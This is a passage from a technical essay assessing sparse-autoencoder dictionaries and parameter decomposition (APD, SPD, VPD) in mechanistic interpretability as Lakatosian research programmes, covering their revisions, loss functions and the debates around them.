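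Splitting and absorption prompted a more interesting change, the nested dictionaries that Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 entries had to reconstruct each activation as well as possible on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. Because the early entries must reconstruct the activation for "short" without the later ones, a specialised entry further down the list can no longer replace a general entry such as "starts with S" on that word. With 40 entries active on average, the absorption rate fell from 0.49 to 0.05, and the number of entries needed to identify a first letter fell from three to one. Reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

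Two further revisions changed what the dictionary has to reproduce. An ordinary dictionary may use entries to represent variation that later layers ignore. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* introduced end-to-end training, which instead trains the dictionary to keep the network's final output the same when rebuilt activations replace the real ones. Transcoders also changed the training target, in response to the complaint that dictionaries leave out the computation itself.

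An ordinary transcoder still treats each layer separately, so a feature that the network carries through many layers is repeated in several dictionaries. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of every later MLP layer, so one entry can replace several copies.

### Predictions that interventions confirmed

Dictionary training does not optimise for the effect of switching a feature on, so that effect is a fair test. When Bricken and colleagues switched on their base64 feature, the model wrote base64, and switching on a feature for Arabic script made it write Arabic. Also in 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues reported features with predictable effects on a model's output, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

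These experiments succeeded, but they are better evidence that features are directions than that dictionaries find the right ones. One can also find a direction that steers a model towards Arabic without a dictionary, by averaging the model's activations on Arabic text and subtracting the average on other text.

A later experiment separated the prediction more fully from the data used to build the method. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled dictionary features with the tags that users had given Stack Exchange posts. They labelled a feature "baseball", for example, if its activity picked out the posts with that tag. They then fixed the feature at a high value while the model answered unrelated instructions, and a second model rated whether baseball came up naturally. They had tuned the procedure on one layer and seven forums, and held out another layer and four forums.

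The features steered the model nearly as well as LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to the weights, but not as well as asking for the topic in the prompt. This was partly because features that looked unlikely to steer well had been discarded. But Jørgensen and Hansen report that features chosen only for how well they matched their labels also had surprisingly strong effects of the right kind. High sparsity may not have been necessary either, which would be a problem for a programme that relies on sparsity to find meaningful features.

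Dunefsky and colleagues identified a surname feature from a transcoder's weights, which is at least as impressive because they had to commit to an interpretation before seeing any example text.

### Google DeepMind's decision

In April 2024 Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to study their basic science. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team announced that it was deprioritising this research. They reasoned that if dictionaries would eventually help with ambitious tasks, they should already let researchers do something that simpler tools could not.

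They tested classifiers on recognising harmful requests to a language model, including requests disguised by tricks that the training examples did not contain. They expected a classifier that used a few dictionary features to handle new tricks better than an ordinary linear probe, because it would pick up fewer accidental patterns. But the ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar disguises. A classifier with a single dictionary feature could not fit the training examples, and one with about 20 features fitted them but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar disguises. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the activations rebuilt from the dictionaries also did worse than one on the originals, which suggests that relevant information was lost in the rebuilding.

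Smith and colleagues said that this result alone would not have changed their plans. Other groups had found dictionaries similarly disappointing for steering models and removing knowledge from them. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods matched dictionaries even on tasks where dictionaries had first looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. Their blog post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how one apparent advantage after another disappeared once they looked hard for a strong competing method.

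One could still defend the recovery premise against the DeepMind result. Smith and colleagues allow that the model may have no basic concept of harmful intent, in which case the dictionary correctly lacked one and the probe had combined other concepts. But this defence needs independent evidence about the model's concepts, since without it the same defence could excuse any missing feature. Smith and colleagues still found dictionaries useful for finding misleading patterns in their own data, and they praised Matryoshka training as a hopeful sign. They objected that the field had invested too much in a method unlikely to transform the field.

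Jørgensen and Hansen say their steering results partly rebut one of the other negative findings, which they attribute in part to badly labelled features. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, concedes that dictionaries had not helped his own research, but thinks they remain the best attempt so far to find a model's concepts. This is a reason to continue only while there is no better alternative.

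### Dictionaries in late 2026

Work on dictionaries continued after the announcement, much of it on known faults. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka training does not guarantee that the same useful features recur across training runs. *C²R* (June 2026) added another term to the training objective to reduce splitting and absorption. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui et al., 2026) proposed weighting the objective so that dictionaries recover true features better.

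The recovery premise depends heavily on whether separate runs find the same features. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that dictionaries for different models contained mostly similar features, but the question was still open in 2026. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) concludes that a dictionary can function well without containing reproducible features. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (November 2026) addresses the question in its title, which researchers must answer before they can measure reproducibility. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes the method's efficacy as still debated, but grants that dictionaries often produce meaningful features.

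### Were the revisions progressive?

The early programme was progressive by the questions set out above. It correctly predicted that switching on learned features would change a model's behaviour in particular ways, although the training objective did not include these effects. Transcoders added the prediction that one could learn what a feature does from weights alone, which held up in case studies.

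The later revisions have a weaker record. Splitting and absorption result largely from the sparsity penalty, so a dictionary that reduces them fixes a problem the method created. Lakatos criticised the same pattern in Carnap's work. The newer activation functions improved reconstruction, but Kantamneni and colleagues warn that better reconstruction may be a poor predictor of performance on the tasks researchers care about.

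Matryoshka training is the clearest exception. It followed from an explanation of why absorption happens, and it had consequences beyond absorption. Bussmann and colleagues found that their dictionaries were better for removing one concept while leaving others intact. As the dictionaries grew, they also improved or held steady on almost all measures, while other designs often got worse. Training did not directly reward either result. But the evidence comes mostly from one small language model, and some of it uses the kind of score that Korznikov and colleagues have since questioned.

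Members and critics disagree mainly about what the remaining failures mean. Bussmann and colleagues attribute the faults of large dictionaries to a short-sighted training objective and think simple changes can overcome them. Chanin and colleagues see absorption as evidence of fundamental limits to sparse methods. Smith and colleagues think it is extremely hard to tell fixable problems from fundamental ones. The repairs since 2025 support Bussmann and colleagues' view of absorption, but they have not produced convincing evidence that dictionaries recover the features a network uses. The programme has been degenerating on that claim, since its defenders increasingly argue that dictionaries are useful whether or not the claim is true. The programme still produces successful predictions from the more modest claim that dictionaries supply directions which researchers can label and use to change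 a model's behaviour, though simpler methods often work as well or better.

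## What parameter decomposition holds fixed, and whether that makes it a separate programme

The researchers who developed parameter decomposition are more open about their starting assumptions than those who train dictionaries, though they don't call them a hard core. Four premises recur in their papers:

1. A trained network contains mechanisms, meaning distinct parts that do different jobs.
2. Each mechanism is a vector in parameter space, and the mechanisms add up to the network's weights.
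3. Any one input needs only a few of them.
4. The right way to divide the weights is the one that gives the shortest description of what the network does.

Braun and colleagues built the first method on these premises in January 2025. Vigouroux and Sharkey still listed nearly the same requirements in July 2026, after two changes of method. In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, a 2025 episode of the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan asked Sharkey, who leads the work, which parts of the first version he cared about. Sharkey was keen to replace its way of estimating which components matter, and he was open to a better measure of simplicity. He said the fundamental thing was to split the parameters into directions in parameter space. He thought even the requirement that the parts form a sum was a promising choice, but not necessarily the only one.

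### Whether networks have mechanisms

Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) avoid strong assumptions about what a mechanism is, but they assume that a typical network does not use all of its mechanisms on every input, or at least not all to the same degree. Otherwise, they reason, the network would not be modular and nobody could divide it into separable parts. This explains why the method needs the premise but is not evidence for it. The footnote mentioned earlier leaves the premise as something to accept "philosophically", and Braun and colleagues had already qualified their goal with "if such mechanisms exist".

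The premise probably fails for some networks. Small networks trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) may need all their machinery on every input. Sharkey told Filan that the method would then return the original network as one component, and that he was willing to accept this. That seems fair for a network with no separable parts, but one could give the same answer to excuse a failure on any network. The premise is testable only because Sharkey expects language models to be different.

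Parts that always work together pose a related problem. Filan imagined decomposing a car. The steering wheel and the speedometer are both in use whenever the car is running, and describing them together takes no more words than describing them separately, so a method designed to use few active parts would merge them. Sharkey replied that the answer depends on what one wants the car to do. If the aim is only to get from one place to another, removing the speedometer changes little. The brakes are easy to tell from the engine because many stretches of road don't require braking. They agreed that one has to examine the whole range of relevant inputs, since parts that look like one mechanism on a narrow range may turn out to be separate on a wider one.

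In an online discussion of the 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues conceded a version of this difficulty for language models. The method would have trouble separating circuits that were always used at exactly the same times, or many circuits in the same layer that were all in use at every position of every text. It can still find some very common mechanisms. For example, it found two subcomponents that make the model attend to the previous word or word fragment, and both are in use almost everywhere.

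### Why mechanisms should be vectors that add up

The argument for looking in parameter space is that gradient descent trains a network by adjusting its parameter vector, so whatever the network learns ends up there. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) says that if training writes mechanisms directly into the weights, it is natural to look for them there.

Braun and colleagues add that parameter space is suited to representing mechanisms. It contains both the whole network and the zero vector, which does nothing, so other vectors in it could do part of what the network does. A single vector can also span several neurons and layers, as in the example of the blue sky. These points show that mechanisms could be vectors in parameter space, but not that a network's mechanisms combine by simple addition, which Braun and colleagues treat as a further assumption.

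Requiring the components to add up to the network's weights rules out very little by itself. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a fake decomposition that would pass. It has one invented component for each text in the training data, which gives the right output on that text, and a last component equal to the real weights minus all the invented ones. The components add up exactly and each text needs only one of them, but they don't explain how the network works. The fake fails only because of a further condition, that the unneeded components can be removed in any combination. If some of the invented components stay alongside the right one, they will usually ruin the output. This condition was already in an appendix to the 2025 paper, so it was not a later repair.

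A commenter on one of Sharkey's essays raised a different difficulty, that two unrelated mechanisms might each need the full value of the same weight. If the weight is 1, giving each mechanism a 1 makes the total 2 instead of 1. One could turn the shared weight into a third component that both kinds of input use, and a few such cases would do no harm. But if networks share weights like this everywhere, the number of components needed on each input will grow until the only accurate decomposition is the whole network. How common such sharing is remains an open question.

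A method can work in parameter space without requiring its parts to add up to the weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* mentions a related method, Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, which also looks for rarely used directions in parameter space. It reconstructs gradients, which measure how a small change in the weights would affect the output, rather than the weights. The commitment to working in parameter space therefore looks more basic than the requirement that the parts add up to the weights.

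### Few parts and short descriptions

The two-by-two matrices described earlier show how an input can leave part of a network idle. Experiments must measure how much of a real network is idle on a given input. The method rewards decompositions that need few parts, so a low count is evidence that the rest is idle only if the remaining parts still reproduce the network's output.

The preference for short descriptions comes from the minimum description length principle, according to which the best description of some data is the shortest one. Here a short description uses few components, each simple. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) defines a network's mechanisms as whatever components meet the method's requirements. According to a footnote, these requirements can conflict, so in practice the researchers decide how much weight to give each one. Different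 weights could produce different "mechanisms" from the same network.

Nobody yet has a satisfactory measure of simplicity. The first method counted ranks, and Braun and colleagues acknowledge that this may treat a computation spread over two layers as more complex than the same computation in one. A deeper problem is that researchers want a short description of the computation, including what happens at the nonlinear functions, but the method in the 2026 paper shortens only the description of the parameters in use. Bushnaq and colleagues call this "merely a proxy measure" and have no reason to think they have chosen the best one. Filan suggested that the description-length principle ought to settle how many components to use, but Sharkey expected it to give only a range of reasonable trade-offs.

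### A true decomposition or the best description

Filan also asked why the method should find mechanisms that different inputs share. Suppose one input uses components 1, 3 and 5, and another uses 2, 4 and 6. Each uses only three, so this decomposition would seem to score well on the number of components per input, even if the network handles both inputs in the same way. Sharkey answered that training pulls the components towards what the network really does, so duplicates should merge. Filan pointed out that this works only if a true decomposition exists. The alternative is that the method constructs the most convenient description it can.

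Sharkey said he had not made up his mind. In a toy network, the researchers know the intended answer because they designed the task. But if someone offered an equivalent description with more parts, or more complicated ones, they would reject it for being longer, not for being false. Sharkey suggested that even a network someone has designed may have no true explanation, only better and worse ones.

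The 2026 paper leaves open whether parameter decomposition discovers the form of a network's computation or chooses a convenient description of it. Bushnaq and colleagues say that their approach derives this form from the network itself, which suggests that there is something to discover. But they also defend leaving out circuits that affect the output only in extremely rare cases. They call the shorter description "mostly" faithful and say the trade-off is usually worth it to them, which is closer to choosing a convenient description.

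The two views call for different tests. If a true decomposition exists, separate training runs should find much the same components, and a short description could still be wrong. If researchers only want the best description, two runs could disagree and both be acceptable, provided their descriptions are equally short and accurate. This second view is easier to defend but claims less, since saying that a network has mechanisms then means little more than that it can be described briefly. Lakatos's criteria require the claim that a true decomposition exists, because that claim can fail in more ways.

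### The argument against studying activations in isolation

Much of the case for parameter space came from an argument against the alternative. In announcing the first method, Apollo Research said that decomposing activations layer by layer into features, and then connecting the features into circuits, "may not be the way to go". Its researchers distinguished features of the activations, which describe patterns in a layer's outputs, from features of the model, which the network's own computation uses. Their argument has three premises:

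1. A layer's activations contain patterns from the data that the network never uses.
2. What makes something a feature of the model is how later parts of the network use it.
3. A method that examines one layer's activations in isolation cannot see that use, so it has to choose features by some other standard, such as sparsity.

It follows that the method may find features of the activations that are not features of the model.

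For the first premise, they imagined a network that receives two numbers, x and y, which always lie on a complicated curve. The network makes no use of this relationship, but someone who studied its activations would find the curve and might think it important. For the second, they imagined a layer of ten neurons that approximates x² by adding ten bent lines. Later layers read only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space, the one that gives x². The nine directions at right angles to it are by-products, but nothing in the activations shows this.

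Their example for the third premise has four objects: a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. Later layers read colour and shape separately. A dictionary could describe each object with two entries, one for colour and one for shape, or with a single entry such as "blue square". Sparsity favours the single entry, even though the network never uses the combination.

Parameter decomposition has an advantage here that takes only a little arithmetic to see. Describe each object by four numbers that stand for blue, red, square and circle:

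```
blue square + red circle  = (1,0,1,0) + (0,1,0,1) = (1,1,1,1)
blue circle + red square  = (1,0,0,1) + (0,1,1,0) = (1,1,1,1)
```

A part of a weight matrix is linear, so its outputs for the red circle and the blue square must add up to the same total as its outputs for the blue circle and the red square. If it gives zero for the red circle, the blue circle and the red square, it must give zero for the blue square too, so no part of the matrix can respond to blue squares alone. A dictionary entry can, because its encoder includes a nonlinear function. For example, ReLU(blue + square − 1) is 1 for the blue square and 0 for the others. Restricting the parts to the network's own weights could therefore prevent some errors that dictionaries make, though not all, because a component might still respond to other objects in ways that a later ReLU hides.

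Some commenters pointed out that researchers can switch a feature on or off and see whether the output changes, or train dictionaries to preserve the final output. The Apollo researchers answered that both methods use information about later computation, which is what they were asking for. This makes their argument sound but fairly narrow, since it is about ordinary sparse autoencoders and explicitly excludes transcoders and end-to-end dictionaries. They still doubted that these would solve every problem. One commenter explained that if a layer merely rotates the complicated curve, a transcoder will still find the curve, because it is present both before and after the rotation.

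Another commenter thought the wrong breakdown did little harm. Red squares and red circles together cover everything red, so one can work out the effect of "red" from those two entries. The Apollo researchers replied that the same defence applies to neurons, which also preserve all the information needed to work everything out. Decomposition is supposed to do that work. Their reply is convincing if the aim is to learn how the network computes, but less so if the aim is mainly a readable list of the concepts a model represents.

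A further objection was that weights alone do not show what a network is about. The same weights could distinguish two harmless things in one setting and two dangerous things in another. Parameter decomposition does not try to avoid this problem. It uses a large sample of inputs to decide which components matter, and researchers interpret those components by looking at example texts.

The Apollo researchers agreed that their argument was not conclusive. They listed three possible remedies: guess the structure of the computation in advance, use activations or gradients from several layers, or use the weights. The argument therefore supports better dictionaries as much as parameter decomposition. Their other reason for choosing the weights was that these contain the network's whole functional structure.

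### A crisis and a possible third wave

Sharkey placed this dispute in a longer history in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025). He used Kuhn's account of science, in which scientists work within a shared framework until unsolved anomalies build up and cause a crisis, when they begin to question its foundations. According to Sharkey, mechanistic interpretability inherited its general framework from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the tradition of modelling thought with artificial neural networks. He identified two "waves" of work within that framework. From about 2012 to 2021, researchers looked for meaning in single neurons and similar units, until polysemantic neurons became too great an obstacle. From 2022 they studied superposition and then trained dictionaries.

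Sharkey thought that this second wave entered a crisis in 2025, and that Google DeepMind's negative results were the final trigger. His list of anomalies includes the failures of dictionaries described earlier, the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature, and feature geometry. For instance, the direction a dictionary finds for Einstein lies near the directions for other things to do with physics or Germany. If features were independent basic units, there would be no obvious reason for this.

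Parameter decomposition reverses the order of explanation by making mechanisms the basic unit. Sharkey defines a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. On this view, directions for physics-related things are similar because the network applies the same physics-related computation to all of them. Sharkey admitted to Filan that this might only move the problem to the components, which could also turn out to have an unexplained geometry.

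He declined to call parameter decomposition a third wave because it resolved the anomalies only "in theory", and a third wave would need more scalable methods, experiments and a new consensus. He was writing before the second and third versions of the method appeared. Kuhn's test depends partly on what a field agrees on, so it cannot settle whether parameter decomposition has a hard core of its own.

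### One programme or two

Adam Shai, commenting on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, doubted that parameter decomposition was very different from the second wave. He took a passage in which Sharkey defines features by reference to mechanisms, replaced "parameter decomposition" with "activation decomposition", and described mechanisms as circuits of decomposed activations. The passage still made sense, and he asked why decomposing parameters is so fundamentally different. Sharkey agreed that his approach keeps most second-wave ideas, because he and his colleagues designed it mainly to solve second-wave problems. But he thought it differed in important ways.

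Filan similarly suggested that the method was almost a sparse autoencoder for the network. Sharkey accepted many of the parallels. Both methods try to describe a network with as few objects as possible, but parameter decomposition works on the network's computations, while sparse autoencoders work on the results of those computations.

| | Activation dictionaries | Parameter decomposition |
|---|---|---|
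| Additive parts | directions that sum approximately to an activation | components that sum to the weights |
| Few parts per input | yes | yes |
| Preferred description | a short one of the activations | a short one of the parameters in use |
| Where the parts come from | a new network trained to imitate or rebuild | the original network's weights |
| Basic unit | feature | mechanism |

One could treat the first three rows as a single hard core and the choice of what to split as part of the protective belt. Parameter decomposition would then be a large revision of the dictionary programme, comparable to transcoders. Its successes would count for the shared programme, and we would ask only whether it improves on earlier versions of that programme. Dictionaries could fail completely without counting against the core.

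If there are two programmes, their shared premises give neither an advantage, since both would lead us to expect parts that are rarely used and easy to label. Parameter decomposition can gain on its rival only through results that depend on using the network's own weights. For example, the number of useful components should stop growing when researchers allow more of them, and a calculated edit to a component should change the intended behaviour.

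Transcoders make the boundary less clear, because they also deal with computations. But Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a transcoder usually has much wider layers than the part it replaces, so it can compute things the original could not. Every combination of parameter components, by contrast, is a set of weights the original network could have had.

The two-programme reading fits the researchers' behaviour better. They have replaced most of the first method's machinery but have never gone back to decomposing activations. They also expect future methods to resemble the current one "in spirit" even if key parts need rethinking, which is how Lakatos would expect people to talk about a hard core. The plans for development differ too, since dictionary researchers have designed separate tools for different parts of a network, while Sharkey wanted one method that would work on any architecture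 without modification. Still, the programmes are closely related, and evidence that networks do not work through small numbers of active parts would count against both.

Filan noticed that the earliest experiments could do little to distinguish finding mechanisms from finding features, because each mechanism in the first toy networks handled exactly one input feature. Sharkey shared the concern and suggested a better test, a network that compresses its inputs, rotates the compressed vector and expands it. Every input needs the whole rotation, so the method should return the rotation as a single component that corresponds to no feature.

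## How the method was revised from APD to SPD to VPD

The researchers have published three versions of parameter decomposition: attribution-based (APD) in January 2025, stochastic (SPD) in June 2025 and adversarial (VPD) in 2026. Each version uses gradient descent to train a set of parts to minimise a loss, a number that is larger the further the parts fall short of the method's requirements. The losses differ mainly in how they check that a part is unnecessary for a given input.

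The researchers wanted to check that one can remove idle parts in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output, a condition given in the APD paper's appendix. Braun and colleagues could not test this directly because 100 idle parts allow about 10³⁰ combinations, even before counting partial removals. All three versions of the method approximate this condition, and two small examples show why it has to be so strict.

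### Two decompositions that the condition excludes

Suppose that on some input two parts contribute 5 and −5 to a network's output, and the other parts contribute 2:

```
both kept:            2 + 5 - 5  =   2
both removed:         2          =   2
only the 5 removed:   2 - 5      =  -3
only the -5 removed:  2 + 5      =   7
```

Someone who tested only the removal of both parts would conclude that the input needs neither. But editing just one of them would change the output, so both are important on this input under the stricter condition.

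The other example is the fake decomposition described earlier, which amounts to a lookup table of the training data. A small version is possible with the matrix W from the first section, if the training data contain only the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1):

```
    W            F1           F2            R
[ 1   1 ]     [ 2  0 ]     [ 0  0 ]     [ -1   1 ]
[ 1  -1 ]  =  [ 0  0 ]  +  [ 2  0 ]  +  [ -1  -1 ]
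```

F1 returns (2, 0) on the input (1, 1) and F2 returns (0, 2) on (1, −1), both matching W. R is whatever remains of W. The three parts add up to W, each input needs only one rank-one part, and every output is correct. By these measures the fake is as good as the genuine split into A and B. But F1 and F2 do not depend on the second input number, so they do not capture what W does with it. On the new input (2, 0), W returns (2, 2), as do A and B together, but F1 and F2 together return (4, 4).

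On (1, 1), the supposedly idle parts F2 and R contribute (0, 2) and (0, −2), which cancel just as 5 and −5 did. Removing R alone changes the output from (2, 0) to (2, 2). The lookup table relies on this cancellation, so it fails the same condition. It would pass if F2 and R were also counted as important, but then each input would need all three parts, while the genuine split needs only one.

Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) give a further reason for the condition. Researchers want to combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole network. If one set of parts explains the first input and another set explains the second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. A and B pass this test, but F1 and F2 fail because together they give (2, 2) on (1, 1).

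### APD: attributions, top-k selection and rank

For each input, APD first estimates how much each full-length component P matters. If f₁ to f_d are the network's d outputs and ∇f_o is the gradient of output o with respect to the weights, the attribution of component c is

```
A_c(x) = √( (1/d) · Σ_o (∇f_o(x) · P_c)² )
```

This is an estimate of how far the outputs would move if one removed the component, on the assumption that they change in proportion to the weights. The method then selects the components with the largest attributions, runs the network with only those, and compares the result with the original output. Here k is the average number of components selected per input, which the researchers set in advance. The loss has three terms:

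```
L_APD     = L_sum + β · L_minimal + α · L_simple

L_sum     = squared difference between the weights and P_1 + ... + P_C
L_minimal = distance between the original output and the output
            of the selected components
L_simple  = Σ |λ|^p over the singular values λ of the selected components
```

The last term is a substitute for rank. A matrix's rank is the number of its nonzero singular values, and gradient descent cannot reduce a count directly. With an exponent p below 1, the term is smaller for a few large singular values than for many small ones with the same sum. For p = ½, two singular values of 1 give 2, while one singular value of 2 gives about 1.41.

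APD gives only partial protection against the two fakes. On the input (1, 1), F1, F2 and R each move one of the two outputs by 2, so all three have the same attribution, √2, and the method provides no basis for choosing F1. This tie is a useful warning sign, but the loss does not penalise it. Once APD has selected its components, it tests only the removal of all the others at once, which is the one combination in which parts that cancel do no harm. The loss is therefore weaker than the definition in the appendix.

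Braun and colleagues acknowledged practical problems, including that gradient-based attributions can be badly wrong when the network saturates. Suppose an output rises with some internal quantity until the output reaches 1, then stays flat, and one component has raised the quantity from 0 to 3. A small change to the component does not affect the output, so the component's attribution is zero, even though removing it would take the output from 1 to 0.

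It was also hard to choose k. One toy network had 100 input features, each present on one input in a hundred, so an average input had one. With k = 1, some batches contained more features than the method could select components for, and it tended to merge two features into one component. With k = 1.28, the method could select more components than some batches needed, and some features spread over several components. The researchers knew roughly what k should be for this network, but they would not know for a language model. The simplicity term also penalised the size of the singular values, which made the components slightly too small. Since each component was as large as the network, the memory needed could grow with the square of the number of weights.

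### SPD: rank-one parts and random masks

SPD replaced most of this machinery. It introduced the rank-one subcomponents described earlier, which save a great deal of memory. In the 2026 language model, the researchers decompose about 28 million weights, starting with 38,912 subcomponents. Storing these as full vectors would take about 1.1 trillion numbers, compared with about 121 million as rank-one pieces.

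SPD also dropped attributions and k. It trains a small extra network for each subcomponent to predict its causal importance g, a number from 0 to 1 that says how far an input requires the subcomponent. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

```
m = g + (1 - g) · r
```

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays intact. If g is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 0.95, the method may weaken the subcomponent by at most 5%. Each subcomponent has its own r, so training samples many different combinations of partial removals. The loss is

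```
L_SPD = L_sum + β₁ · L_random + β₂ · L_random, one matrix at a time
              + β₃ · Σ |g|^p
```

The two random terms measure how far the masked network's output is from the original. The last term penalises the importances, which pushes training to remove as much as possible while keeping the output close to the original. Without this penalty, training could set every importance to 1 and never remove anything.

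This deals with the pair that contributes 5 and −5. If both have an importance of 0, the error in the output is 5 times the difference between two independent random numbers. The average squared error is 25/6, or about 4.2, whereas removing both together gives an error of 0. Training can therefore reduce the error by raising their importances.

Most of these changes removed difficulties that APD had created, but they followed from the programme's plan and so count as heuristic progress in Lakatos's sense. Braun and colleagues had suggested lower-rank components and learned masks, and had already found on a toy network that rank-one components largely avoided the dilemma over k.

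SPD also added some testable content. An importance of 0.3 implies that one can reduce a subcomponent to 30% of its strength on a given input without much changing the model's output, however much the other unimportant subcomponents are reduced. Anyone can check this on new text. APD's attributions only ranked components and set no such limit.

However, part of this gain came from training on what had been a test. Bushnaq and colleagues had used an early version of the random-mask loss only to check finished decompositions, until Stefan Heimersheim suggested training on it, according to the SPD paper's acknowledgements. Good scores on the old check now support the method less strongly, because the method optimises for them. On Worrall's view of evidence, a result the researchers used to build the method cannot also count as a successful prediction, so they needed a harder check.

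### SPD's apparent splitting

The researchers had argued that parameter decomposition should not suffer from feature splitting, because duplicate parts would make the sum wrong. But the SPD paper contains a result that looks like splitting. In one toy network, an output matrix of rank 50 should have yielded 50 subcomponents that always act together. When the researchers raised β₃, the penalty on importance, they instead got about 100, roughly one for each input feature. At the time, they attributed this to setting the penalty too high. The importances had also fallen well below 1, and the masked network reproduced the original poorly.

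In 2026 they traced most of it to the function that turned the extra network's raw outputs into importances. SPD multiplied negative outputs by 0.01 instead of cutting them off at 0, because cutting them off would have left no gradient there, and a subcomponent whose raw output fell below 0 might never have recovered. A raw output of −50 therefore became an importance of −0.5, and the mask could then be anything from −0.5 to 1.

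The SPD paper defended this choice by arguing that if a subcomponent has no influence on the output, reversing its sign should do no harm. But the penalty used a different version of the function, which treated every negative importance as 0. Training could therefore use subcomponents with their signs reversed without increasing the penalty.

In VPD, the value used in the mask cannot fall below 0. When the raw output is negative, a small gradient still passes through, but only if it would raise the importance. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the splitting "largely disappeared" with this change.

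The explanation was testable, which counts against dismissing it as a convenient excuse. If the fault lay elsewhere, the splitting should have persisted after the repair. The repair also restored the original definition, which had always restricted importances to the range from 0 to 1. However, "largely" leaves some of the splitting unexplained. The splitting also appeared under a stronger penalty, whereas in activation dictionaries it appears when the dictionary grows. The correction therefore removes an apparent counterexample, but it is not evidence that larger decompositions avoid splitting.

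### VPD: masks chosen to do damage

Random masks are good at detecting two large parts that cancel, but much worse at detecting many small ones. Suppose 1,200 subcomponents have an importance of 0 on some input, and 600 of them each add 0.01 to an output while the other 600 each subtract 0.01. With random masks, the changes mostly offset one another, and the output typically moves by about 0.1. Removing only the 600 that subtract moves it by 6, which is 60 times as much. Random sampling would practically never produce that combination.

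Random masking would also almost never remove all the unimportant subcomponents at once. The average of 1,000 random numbers between 0 and 1 is nearly always within 0.03 of one half, so a typical random mask leaves these subcomponents at about half strength overall.

Bushnaq and colleagues write that random masks were enough in many toy settings, but that several faults appeared when they applied SPD to language models. An optimiser could find masks that did much more damage than random ones, although the definition of importance permitted those masks. VPD therefore trains against such an optimiser, called the adversary. The formula for the mask stays the same, but the adversary adjusts the values of r by gradient ascent to make the output as wrong as possible. The full loss, with the weights used for the language model, is

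```
L_VPD = 0.5 · L_adversarial + 0.5 · L_random
      + 0.0002 · Σ |g|^p  +  0.0001 · L_frequency
      + 10,000,000 · L_delta
```

The weights differ so widely because the terms have very different natural sizes. Bushnaq and colleagues kept the random masks mainly because training can stall early without them. To save computation, they carry the adversary's values of r over from one training step to the next and update them three times per step. Training might favour decompositions that keep this adversary stuck at weak values of r, so the researchers evaluate finished decompositions with a new adversary.

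They also trained a control decomposition with the same settings but no adversary. The version trained with the adversary reproduced the model's predictions much better, especially when the values of r were small. Random masks rarely reach that region, so the improvement fits the explanation for SPD's failure.

The delta term closes another gap. SPD trained the subcomponents to add up to the network's weights, but the match was only approximate, and the small difference could in principle contain some of the computation. VPD treats the difference as an extra part of each matrix:

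```
Δ = W - (sum of the subcomponents of W)
```

The total is now exact by definition. The importance of the leftover, Δ, is fixed at 0, so the adversary may keep or remove any fraction of it, and L_delta separately penalises its size. This adds testable content, because VPD implies that Δ does nothing on any input, whereas SPD implied only that it was small. Fixing the importance at 0 also blocks the rescue of the lookup table described above, because the leftover matrix R is such a Δ and one can no longer declare it important.

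VPD also changed how a subcomponent's importance is predicted, which makes the adversary more necessary. In SPD, the predicting network's only input was how strongly the subcomponent was activated. VPD uses a single transformer that takes in activations from every layer. By the dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues report, this transformer has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the language model under study.

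A predictor this powerful might compute the right answer itself and select whatever parts produce it. The researchers found that near-perfect reconstruction is easy when the importances themselves are used as masks in training, and they regard this as cheating. The real masks make such cheating harder, because the predictor determines which parts must stay but has no control over the rest. The better the predictor, the more the case for the decomposition depends on whether the rest really is harmless.

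### Ping pong and the frequency penalty

When SPD restricted itself to rank-one pieces, its authors concluded that they no longer needed a separate term for simplicity. This was a mistake, because two unrelated rank-one pieces can add up to another one. If both write to the direction u, then

```
u·v₁ᵀ + u·v₂ᵀ = u·(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ
```

A rank-one subcomponent can therefore have two functions. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in their own decompositions, where some subcomponents seemed to take part in one computation when the activations pointed along the direction the subcomponent reads from, and in an unrelated one when they pointed against it.

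Bushnaq and colleagues used *Ping pong computation in superposition* (Gibson, 2025) as a clean theoretical case. It describes an artificial network that runs one of many small circuits at a time without error. In the version they discuss, 64 rank-one circuits fit into layers only 21 neurons wide, and groups of eight circuits share the neurons they read from or write to. The eight matrices in a group sum to a single rank-one matrix. Since only one circuit runs at a time, each input needs exactly one subcomponent, whether there are 64 separate ones or eight merged ones. The penalty on importance is therefore the same in both cases, and nothing else in SPD's loss favours the 64 separate subcomponents.

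VPD's frequency penalty breaks the tie. If s is the sum of a subcomponent's importances (each raised to the power p) over a batch of text, the penalty is proportional to the sum of

```
s · log₂(1 + s)
```

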